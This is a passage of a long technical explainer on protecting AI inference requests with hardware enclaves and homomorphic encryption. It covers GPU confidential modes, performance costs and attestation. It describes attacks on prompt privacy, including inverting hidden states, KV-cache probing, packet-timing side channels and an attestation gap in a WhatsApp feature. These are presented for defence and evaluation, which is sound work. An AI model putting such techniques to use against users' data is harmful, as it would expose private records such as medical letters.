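# Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption for AI workloads: how each protects a request, how to check it, and how to state it truthfully

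## What the operator of a cloud model can see

Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption both protect data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across a network, but most programs can only work on readable data, so the data must be decrypted first. With a cloud service, that happens on somebody else's machine. Large language models often run in the cloud because the bigger ones need data-centre hardware, and people send them medical records, contracts and other private information.

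The operator of a cloud model is whoever runs the machines it runs on, including the cloud provider's staff and the host software they control. Plaintext is data in readable form, and ciphertext is the same data encrypted. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being computed on). Encryption at rest and in transit is now routine. Cloud models raise the newer problem of protecting data in use.

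### One letter, there and back

A doctor wants a five-line summary of a two-page hospital discharge letter. The doctor's device opens a connection with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, and encrypts the letter before sending it. Someone watching the hospital's Wi-Fi sees only ciphertext. At the data centre the letter reaches a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. In many services TLS ends there, and the letter is plaintext from then on. The serving software, which loads the model and feeds requests to it, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the main processor's memory to a graphics processor, or GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic. The model produces the summary one token at a time, and the service encrypts it before sending it back. If the service keeps a copy of the conversation, it may well encrypt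 the disk, but it usually holds the key too.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's own protected AI cloud, lists ways plaintext can leak from an ordinary cloud. A load balancer that terminates TLS can log thousands of whole requests while an engineer is troubleshooting it. A software update can add logging that no outsider would notice. Administrators have remote shells for emergencies, and one of them might accidentally copy user data while rescuing a failing server. Ransomware gangs target administrators' credentials to get the same access. Apple has a product to promote. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, is much less enthusiastic about the products on sale, but its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) also starts from the problem that encryption at rest and in transit doesn't stop a cloud provider from reading the memory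 of the virtual machines it hosts.

An operator's ability to read users' requests does not show that it does so, and many operators promise not to. But Apple points out that outsiders generally cannot check this promise, and that operators often have no lasting way to enforce it on their own staff and software.

The server also holds the letter as numbers. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and stores related numbers in a KV cache so that it need not process the same text twice. These numbers carry information about the text, even though they look like noise. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for the design behind most chat models, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. It also gives a procedure for recovering a prompt from its hidden states. The attacker works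 one token at a time, trying candidates for the next token until the model reproduces the leaked numbers.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried this kind of inversion on ten-token prompts in GPT-2, a small, old model. At its most thorough setting, their method recovered 97.5% of the prompts exactly. In a comparison on 100 prompts, the earlier procedure recovered all of them, at well under a second per token. Their method's errors were mostly on common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly, which leaves little protection for a letter whose sensitive parts are a name and a diagnosis. These results may not hold for two pages of text in a current model, partly because their method was less reliable at later positions than at early ones. The attacker also needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model,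 which the operator of an ordinary service has.

Caches can also outlast the request. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which a provider could recover a prompt from the cache of a single layer of the model. It also describes an attack in which an ordinary customer reconstructs another customer's prompt by guessing at the text and using the order in which the service answers requests to tell when a guess matches text already in the cache. A promise to delete the text of the letter therefore protects less than it seems to if the service keeps the numbers derived from it.

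### The parties and their secrets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, names the parties to a request. The user, here the doctor, wants to keep the letter and its summary from everyone else. The patient has more at stake but no part in the protocol. The model owner trained the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture from users and from whoever hosts it. The operator, which the paper calls the service provider, wants to host the service while assuring both the user and the model owner that it cannot see what they want to protect.

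The chip maker also belongs on the list. It has no interest in the letter, but it keeps secret the keys that its processors use to sign statements about themselves, as well as much of the processors' internal design. Everyone who relies on those signatures relies on the chip maker to guard the keys.

*SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference, sets out two competing aims: the user should not learn the model's weights, and the provider should not learn the prompt. An ordinary cloud service achieves the first by hosting the model remotely, although users can still try to copy the model by asking it a great many questions. It does nothing to hide the prompt from the provider. Letting a doctor download the model and run it locally would keep the prompt private, but it would also give away the weights, and a hospital laptop may be too small to run the model.

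One company can fill several of these roles. Apple designs the chips for its AI cloud, writes the software and runs the machines. A model developer that rents servers is the model owner and probably the author of the serving software, while the cloud provider is at least part of the operator. The trust boundary is a line around every person, program and component that could read or alter the letter if it misbehaved. The hardware and software inside that line make up the trusted computing base. For the doctor using an ordinary service, the boundary includes the load balancer, the host's operating system, the serving software, the hardware, and every administrator with remote shell access.

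### Reading, altering and withholding

Security specialists split protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the doctor reads the letter or its summary. Integrity means that the chosen model produced the summary from this letter, with no tampering on the way. Availability means that the summary arrives. An operator could fail on any one of these alone. For example, it might keep the letter secret but swap in a cheaper model that leaves a penicillin allergy out of the summary.

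*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, expresses integrity as Output = Program(Input), where the program is the one the user thinks is running. It also explains why a user who cares only about secrecy should still care about integrity. A patient's question could travel over a perfectly private channel and still leak if the model's software forwards every prompt to an insurance company.

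Encryption by itself protects only confidentiality. HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance on cloud storage of patient records that encryption does not ensure that malware hasn't corrupted the records or that staff can get at them in an emergency. HHS adds that a cloud company holding a hospital's encrypted records still has legal duties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, even if it has no key and cannot read them.

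Availability can be dealt with quickly, because neither an enclave nor homomorphic encryption provides it. Whoever controls the machine can switch it off.

### Five tools

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same hash under a sound modern function, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

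A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but does not show that the message is true.

An *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor designed to prevent the host system from reading or changing its contents. It can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The hardware encrypts what the enclave writes to main memory, so an administrator who dumps that memory gets ciphertext. Inside the processor, the program works on plaintext as usual.

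*Attestation* uses hashes and signatures to show a remote user what is in an enclave. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and configuration loaded into it, called the measurement, and signs a report containing it. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker's own key, the root of trust, which the user must trust without further checks. If the signature is valid and the doctor's device recognises the measurement, the device encrypts the letter with a key from the report so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Confidential computing means processing plaintext inside an attested hardware enclave.

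Whether the provider can read a request depends on where the encryption ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which TLS ends at the provider's entry point and the provider then passes the letter to an enclave. This can still protect the model owner's weights, but it doesn't keep the doctor's letter private from the provider, which has already had it in plaintext.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. As a toy example, suppose a user wants a server to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. The user adds a secret 7 to the first and a secret 11 to the second, then sends 27 and 41. The server returns 68, and the user subtracts 18 to get 50. Real schemes must also support multiplication, and they rest on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In general, the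 user sends Encrypt(*x*), the server computes Encrypt(*f*(*x*)) without the secret key, and the user decrypts the result to get *f*(*x*), or a close approximation to it in the schemes that suit neural networks. For the letter, *x* is the text and *f* is the language model.

Until recently, running a language model on encrypted input was mostly theory. Apple assumes in its description that the server needs the request unencrypted, and in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic set homomorphic encryption aside as too immature for inference at the necessary scale. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, have since run an encrypted input through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model. The user's device turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and keeps the secret key. The server holds the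 weights in plaintext but the prompt only as ciphertext. This shows that the server doesn't strictly need the prompt in plaintext, but the run took about six minutes for 128 tokens, so most work still requires plaintext in practice.

### Where the two methods part on integrity

Attestation gives the doctor evidence about which program received the letter, but homomorphic encryption does not. The Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison lists code integrity as a property of a typical enclave but not of typical homomorphic encryption, which cannot by itself show that the server carried out the right operations. Fan and colleagues therefore assume an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

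Without that assumption, the server could run the letter through a different model or, where the scheme supplies the user's public key, encrypt a fabricated summary with it. The doctor's device would decrypt the result without showing an error. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, ruling this out takes further demanding techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a server prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secrets involved. This gap matters for a discharge summary because a wrong dose may harm the patient more than a leaked one.

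### Who could read the letter

The table below compares only confidentiality across an ordinary cloud service, an enclave that receives the letter directly from the user's device, homomorphic encryption, and a model that runs entirely on that device.

| Party | Ordinary cloud | Enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Model on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Yes, through memory, logs or a remote shell | No, if the isolation holds and the device checked the attestation first | No, if the encryption is sound and the secret key stays on the device | No remote host exists; whoever administers the device could read it |
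| Someone with physical access | Yes, by tapping the server's memory or the links between its chips | Possibly; chip makers do not promise to stop physical attacks | No, if the encryption is sound, since the server holds only ciphertext | Possibly, with the device in hand or measuring equipment beside it |
| Chip maker | Only if it built a back door into the hardware | Yes, if it helps a fake enclave pass attestation or built in a back door | No for the server's chip; a back door in the user's own device would do it | Only if it built a back door into the device |
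| Author of the serving software | Yes, if the code logs or forwards requests | Yes, if the code inside the enclave lets the letter out | No for code on the server; the code that encrypts on the device could leak it | Only if the app sends the letter elsewhere |
| Network observer | Not the text, if TLS holds; packet sizes and timing can reveal the kind of request | Not the text, if the encryption to the enclave holds; sizes and timing can still leak | Not the text, if the encryption is sound; the amount of ciphertext may reveal its length | No, if the app works offline |

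The enclave column has the most conditions, and its weakest cell is physical access. The Consortium says confidential computing should address simple physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, but ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The vendors' position is the safer guide for anyone deciding whether to send the letter, because the vendors promise no more than that. Allen and colleagues conclude that users must trust the cloud provider to guard its servers against physical attack, even though the enclave was supposed to shut the provider out. ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing for protection from a provider that might be actively hostile.

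The chip maker's cell describes an unlikely danger that the design cannot rule out. According to Allen and colleagues, nothing in an attestation protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce valid attestations for an enclave that is not what it seems. They add that this would not necessarily let them decrypt an enclave already running elsewhere. The victim would have to send the request to the fake enclave.

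The doctor's device can use attestation to check which serving software is running, but not whether that software is trustworthy. A program that writes every letter to an outside log still has a valid measurement. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that a network observer who sees only encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or another person on a café's Wi-Fi, can train a classifier to tell whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. The classifier uses the sizes and timing of the packets as the answer streams back. This is a side channel, meaning information that leaks through the effects of computing and not through the data itself. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with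 ten models and sorted them into six kinds of request, including summarisation, which is what the doctor is asking for. Their classifier picked the right kind 76.7% of the time on average, where random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and it identified the model with 97.7% accuracy.

Those figures come from a test in which sixty prompts were repeated many times and the observer knew the list of possible answers in advance, so the observer should do worse on real traffic. The observer never learns the patient's name this way. An enclave does not by itself hide the sizes and timing of a streamed answer.

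The last column looks best. Apple argues for it on the grounds that users control their own devices and the company keeps no privileged access to them. However, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on locally run models that uses electromagnetic measurements to estimate the model's hidden state, then trains a second network to reconstruct the prompt from it. The reconstruction captures the gist of the prompt, but not necessarily its exact words. The attack requires physical access to the device, which is a much smaller worry for most hospitals than a cloud administrator with a remote shell.

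In both protected cloud columns, an administrator who inspects the server's main memory finds ciphertext, so the two methods are easy to confuse. ACM Queue's article explains that an enclave only gives the illusion of computing on encrypted data, because the processor core works on the raw values, which is why enclaves are fast. While the model runs, the letter exists in plaintext on the server, and its secrecy depends on the barrier around it. Under homomorphic encryption, the prompt and everything computed from it stay encrypted on the server, and the key never leaves the doctor's device.

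## Running a model inside a hardware enclave

For the discharge letter, the barrier has to enclose both the main processor (CPU) and the GPU. Chip makers built enclaves for CPUs first and extended them to GPUs later. Most of the slowdown comes from the connections between the chips.

### From one program to a whole virtual machine

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) puts a single program, or part of one, in an enclave. The programmer divides the application's memory into trusted and untrusted parts, and the operating system stays outside the enclave. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but it makes SGX awkward for language models. According to NVIDIA's 2023 talk *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, code in an SGX enclave cannot call the operating system or its drivers. Programs reach a GPU through its driver, so an SGX enclave cannot use one directly.

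Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) place the security boundary around a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the host program that creates and schedules virtual machines, can ordinarily read all their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still starts the machine, gives it processor time and can shut it down, but it cannot read the machine's private memory. Existing applications run unchanged, and the GPU driver can run inside the virtual machine. However, more software can read the letter in plaintext, including the virtual machine's operating system, the driver and every library that the serving software loads. Anyone with an administrator's login to that virtual machine could read it too.

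*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) says that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key for encrypting memory. An encryption engine in the processor chip's memory controller uses this key, which the host never holds, to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back.

The processor also controls access to each page of memory, because encryption alone would not stop a malicious hypervisor from overwriting a page or swapping one page for another. AMD's earlier SEV gave weaker protection against these attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's white paper on its confidential mode, recommends the SNP version because it protects against attacks on memory integrity.

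Disks and network cards are outside the enclave and cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data bound for them first goes to a shared staging area that the host can also read. Software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt the data before it goes there, using TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for files. If the serving software writes an unencrypted log to an ordinary disk, the operator can read the log. A GPU needs different treatment because it has to compute on the data.

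### Joining the GPU to the enclave

NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

The host switches on confidential computing mode and resets the GPU. According to NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100, the GPU locks its memory during the reset until the firmware has wiped it, removing anything a previous customer left behind. The firmware then sets up a firewall against the host. Next, the driver inside the virtual machine opens a secure session with the GPU. They use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way to agree on a secret over a line that others can read, and derive further keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in bulk. Before sending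 any work, the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation.

Gu and colleagues tested how much the firewall hides by reading the H100's control registers as a snooping host would, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned something else. NVIDIA does not publish what those locations do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

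The firewall also blocks the host from accessing the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. An engine computing on data in this region cannot access memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it in the process.

Neither processor can now access the other's private memory, so the driver encrypts the letter's tokens inside the virtual machine and places the ciphertext in a *bounce buffer*, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between the two processors, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Output tokens return the same way. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect any alteration. Each side also counts the messages and uses its count in the encryption, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check.

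Outsiders can confirm only part of this. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use its GPUs, is mostly closed, and Gu and colleagues could see it collect keys but not what it did with them. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB of data from a B200 to the CPU and logged every call to the decryption routine. The 17,505 calls handled 8.44 GiB in total, which is good evidence that bulk data is encrypted when it crosses the link.

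The CPU also sends commands over the link. To run a small program, called a kernel, on the GPU, it submits a launch command through an encrypted channel to a control processor there. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the driver encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves much of the bookkeeping data around them readable in shared memory.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model too big for one GPU has to run on several, which pass intermediate results to each other over a fast link called NVLink. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a prompt from such results. On Hopper they travel in plaintext, because the multi-GPU mode encrypts transfers between CPU and GPU but not those between GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). The mode assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to a single virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links, but somebody with a probe on them could still read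 the results.

Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but software support came later than the chips. The same release notes, from August 2025, still listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Judging a multi-GPU service therefore requires knowing the driver version and the mode as well as the GPU model.

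The bounce buffer is meant to be temporary. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a virtual machine check a GPU and then give it access to the machine's private memory, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as a faster alternative for Blackwell with a compatible CPU. But Gu and colleagues found from the notes for driver 590 that both GPU generations still relied on staging buffers, and Asad and Grunseid did not yet have TDISP on their system when they wrote in June 2026.

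NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, extends the security boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every bus in it carries encrypted data.

### Plaintext in the GPU's memory

The H100 holds plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and relies on the firewall to block the host's access. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, which is wrong for the H100. The HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker has no exposed wires to probe. In its 2023 paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a tapping device to PCIe or the CPU's memory, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues place opening the package to probe the HBM among the excluded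 attacks, and consider it difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, keeps its memory in separate chips outside the GPU. The wires between the GPU and those chips are exposed, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the card encrypts the traffic on them.

NVIDIA is less clear about whether the B200 encrypts its memory. The release notes describe the B200 just before the RTX PRO 6000 and mention no memory encryption for the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it does. But NVIDIA used almost the same sentence in 2023 about the H100, which doesn't encrypt its HBM. Asad and Grunseid's statement doesn't settle the question, because they took the system's security as given and measured only its speed. They found that HBM performance was unaffected, but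 good encryption hardware might not slow it. The B200 probably holds plaintext behind a firewall, as the H100 does, and a cautious user should assume so. NVIDIA's promise that Vera Rubin "protects" GPU memory could mean either encryption or a firewall.

The table follows the letter through the system, assuming that TLS ends inside the virtual machine.

| Place | Form of the letter, or of data derived from it | What keeps the operator out |
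|---|---|---|
| Network | Ciphertext | TLS |
| CPU registers and caches | Plaintext | The CPU's access controls |
| Memory chips beside the CPU | Ciphertext | A key inside the CPU |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Session keys shared by the driver and the GPU |
| GPU cores and caches | Plaintext | The GPU's firewall |
| H100 memory | Plaintext | The firewall, and packaging that is hard to open |
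| B200 memory | Probably plaintext | The same |
| RTX PRO 6000 memory chips | Ciphertext | Encryption by the GPU |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | Plaintext | One virtual machine owns all the GPUs and switches; nothing stops a physical tap |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Ciphertext, with suitable software | Encryption hardware in the link |
| Disk | Whatever the software inside writes | Disk encryption, if the software uses it |

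A provider therefore overstates the protection if it describes a letter in such a system as "encrypted at all times". On an H100, even the KV cache stays in plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the service keeps it there.

### How much slower it runs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from a low figure, but their method is careful. They ran each workload twice on one server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200s, using the same disks and models, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. The confidential runs used both a TDX virtual machine and the GPU's confidential mode, so the figures measure the combined loss. They measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for poorly configured software and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs.

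The gap between the first two figures comes mostly from how the CPU submits work to the GPU. Submitting one kernel took 3.45 µs with confidential mode off and 15.7 µs with it on. The difference is about 12 µs per launch, however much work the kernel does. In an eight-GPU configuration, the time per launch was higher, at about 31 µs.

To see how this affects a language model, Asad and Grunseid built a simplified imitation of one. It has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus a final output stage, so each decode step takes about 181 launches. A decode step produces the next token for every request the model is handling, which here is eight. They ran it first with the CPU submitting each launch separately, then with a *CUDA graph*, which records the whole sequence once and lets the CPU replay it with a single submission.

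| How the CPU submits the work | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launch separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| One graph for the whole step | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (3.6%) |

Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 µs, but this falls short even in the experiment meant to establish the rule. In the first row, 181 launches at 12.25 µs each come to about 2.2 ms, while the step slowed by 3.7 ms. Launches explain only about 60% of the increase, and the paper does not account for the remaining 1.5 ms. The second row is better evidence that submissions are the main cause. Nearly all the extra time disappears when the separate submissions do, so encryption can't be slowing the arithmetic by much.

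Real serving software falls between the two rows. Asad and Grunseid tested a version of vLLM, a popular open-source server, in which the graph breaks at every attention layer, leaving about 185 submissions per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The rule fits much better here, since 185 submissions would account for almost all of the 2.28 ms added to each step. Larger batches should reduce the percentage because the same fixed delay spreads over a longer step. Asad and Grunseid project that the slowdown per step will fall from 50% to about 15% at production scale.

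SGLang, another open-source server, had a second problem. After each step, the CPU has to read back the new tokens. SGLang normally starts the next step during this read, but in confidential mode the copy through the bounce buffer prevents the overlap. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, throughput dropped 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The GPU also drew less power because it spent more time idle.

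The fix is to move the copy to a separate worker thread. With this and related patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 ran within 1% of its ordinary speed at every load tested, although some combinations of long prompts and long answers slowed it by up to 6.5%. The "before" and "after" figures come from different models, and fixed delays matter less on a bigger, slower one, so the model may account for some of the improvement. However, Asad and Grunseid also report that the worker thread cut the time per token in a single-GPU test from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matched the ordinary mode, so the patch does seem to work. It was not yet standard in the released servers, and a provider that switches on confidential mode without it may well see the 30–40% loss.

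### Several GPUs, and short answers

Software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink. In direct copies between B200s, encryption reduced bandwidth by roughly 11–18% and increased the time for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. How much this slows a user's request depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other.

Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Over repeated runs, encryption reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight, so spreading this model over the whole server gained little speed.

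Those answers are long, which spreads the overhead over many more tokens, since most of the exposed NVLink traffic comes while the model reads the prompt. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14.4%. The doctor's request is similar, with two pages in and five lines out, so the headline figure of 1–3% would be too optimistic for it on such a setup. The 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU had no measurable loss with prompts and answers of the same lengths. A hospital that mostly summarises letters would do better with a model that fits on one GPU.

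Training requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and a model of similar size but different design slowed by 11%. Using FP8, a more compact number format that should save time, increased the slowdown to 24%. The 10–13% range leaves out this result, the worst for training in the paper.

### Results from other hardware

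NVIDIA published its own tests on the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, using a 397-billion-parameter model and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput was 1.0–7.5% lower in confidential mode. NVIDIA has an even more obvious interest in reporting a small slowdown, yet most of its results with 1,024-token prompts show a larger one than Asad and Grunseid's headline figure. Its software already included fixes for the token copy and the launch overhead.

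The throughput loss appears larger on the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single-GPU machine from Google Cloud and served two models at fixed request rates. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But they divide the difference by the confidential throughput, while Asad and Grunseid divide by the ordinary throughput. Calculated Asad and Grunseid's way, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

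| Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, patched software, short answers | Within 1% |
| One B200, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% |
| Four B200s, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, short answers | 14.4% |
| B300, NVIDIA's tests | 1.0–7.5% |
| One H100, two models | 15.0% and 17.5% |

Users of the H100 service would also wait longer for an answer to begin, since the average time to the first token rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. Under heavier load, the larger model's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, whereas in ordinary mode it kept rising to 1.01 per second with 40. A provider that measured only at light load could therefore buy too few machines. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

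This comparison can't show that the older chip is to blame. Wang and colleagues did not profile where the time went. With one GPU there was no NVLink traffic, so the launches and the copying are the likely causes, and on the B200 both depended heavily on the software. The losses they measured fall between the patched and unpatched results on a single B200, so an H100 with the same patches might do considerably better.

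These throughput figures don't include the slowdown in copying data from CPU to GPU. On the B200 system, copying ran at 3.5 GB/s in one test and about 10 GB/s in another, against 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode. Moving 140 GB of weights onto a GPU would therefore take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. The delay matters for a service that often swaps models or moves its KV caches out to CPU memory, but hardly matters for a model that stays loaded all day.

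Large services also often process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, which requires sending KV caches between machines. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU and the network card, so the caches take a slower route. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers over that route, start-up time or attestation. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when the virtual machine starts, so it does not slow later requests.

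## Checking an attestation step by step

In the one-time attestation that NVIDIA describes, the virtual machine checks its own GPU. The doctor's device needs a separate check, which has to finish before the letter leaves the hospital because an enclave can't protect a letter sent to the wrong machine.

### Who checks whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for attestation. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body. An *attester* produces *evidence*, a set of claims about its own hardware and software. A *verifier* compares the evidence with a policy and produces an *attestation result*. A *relying party* uses that result to decide whether to trust the attester, for instance with a medical record. An *endorser*, usually a manufacturer, vouches for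 the attester's ability to produce sound evidence, and a *reference value provider* supplies the known-good measurements.

For the discharge letter, the attester is the confidential virtual machine with its GPU, and the relying party is the doctor's device. The chip makers are the endorsers. Whoever publishes the serving software provides its reference values. The verifier can be a program on the doctor's device or a service elsewhere.

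Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the *background-check model*, the attester sends evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's references. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first and then shows the signed result to any number of relying parties. The passport model saves work for a service with millions of users, but each user sees only the result. A device that runs its own verifier doesn't have to rely on a result from anyone else.

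### Building the measurement

A measurement has to cover many pieces of software with one short value. The usual method keeps a single register and updates it as each component loads:

R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at a known value, such as zero. Each new value depends on the previous one, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A malicious component can't erase its record from the register, because software can only add to it. Finding an input that leads back to a chosen value would require breaking the hash function.

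Many computers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that each stage of start-up hashes the next one before handing over control. The TPM can then sign a *quote* containing the chosen registers.

AMD's processors extend the formula slightly. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, the chip's security processor builds a record for each page of the virtual machine's initial memory. The record contains the measurement so far, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The hash of that record becomes the new measurement. Loading the same code at a different address therefore gives a different measurement.

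In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, its start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover files that the machine later reads from a disk or code that it downloads, so if the serving software arrives that way, the measurement can't identify the program that will read the letter. *Layered attestation* addresses this because the software that the hardware has measured then measures whatever it loads next. Customers can't always get evidence from these upper layers. Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that cloud customers often receive assurances about the hardware and the launch, but little or no view of the code that runs.

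A small omission from the measurement can also let a compromised machine pass attestation. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks auditing a WhatsApp feature that uses AI inside enclaves to process private messages, for example by summarising them. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of high severity. One involved the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. CyberInsider reported that the measurement left these tables out, so a compromised hypervisor could have added fake devices that read messages and encryption keys from memory, and the machine would still have passed attestation. The audit took place before launch, and Meta patched the vulnerabilities, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

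### What the hardware signs

AMD's name for the signed evidence is an attestation report, and Intel's is a quote. An AMD report is about a kilobyte long. These are the fields that matter most to the doctor's device:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The final hash from the launch |
| Policy | Launch settings, including whether debugging is allowed |
| Firmware versions | The version running now, the version behind the signing key, and the oldest version the machine will go back to |
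| Chip identifier | A value unique to the processor |
| User data | 64 bytes chosen by the software in the enclave |
| Signature | Covers all the other fields |

The hardware signs the user data field without interpreting it. Software in the enclave uses this field to tie the report to one conversation, by including a *nonce* (a random number the verifier has just generated) and a hash of the public key for the enclave's encrypted channel. If the software's claims don't fit in the field's 64 bytes, it lists them in a separate document, a *manifest*, and puts only the manifest's hash in the field.

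AMD's chips derive the signing key from a secret fused into the silicon and from the firmware version, so a chip gets a new key with each firmware update. AMD's certificate for the key also includes the version. A verifier can therefore check the firmware version against the certificate instead of relying on a number that the machine supplied.

### Checking the processor's report

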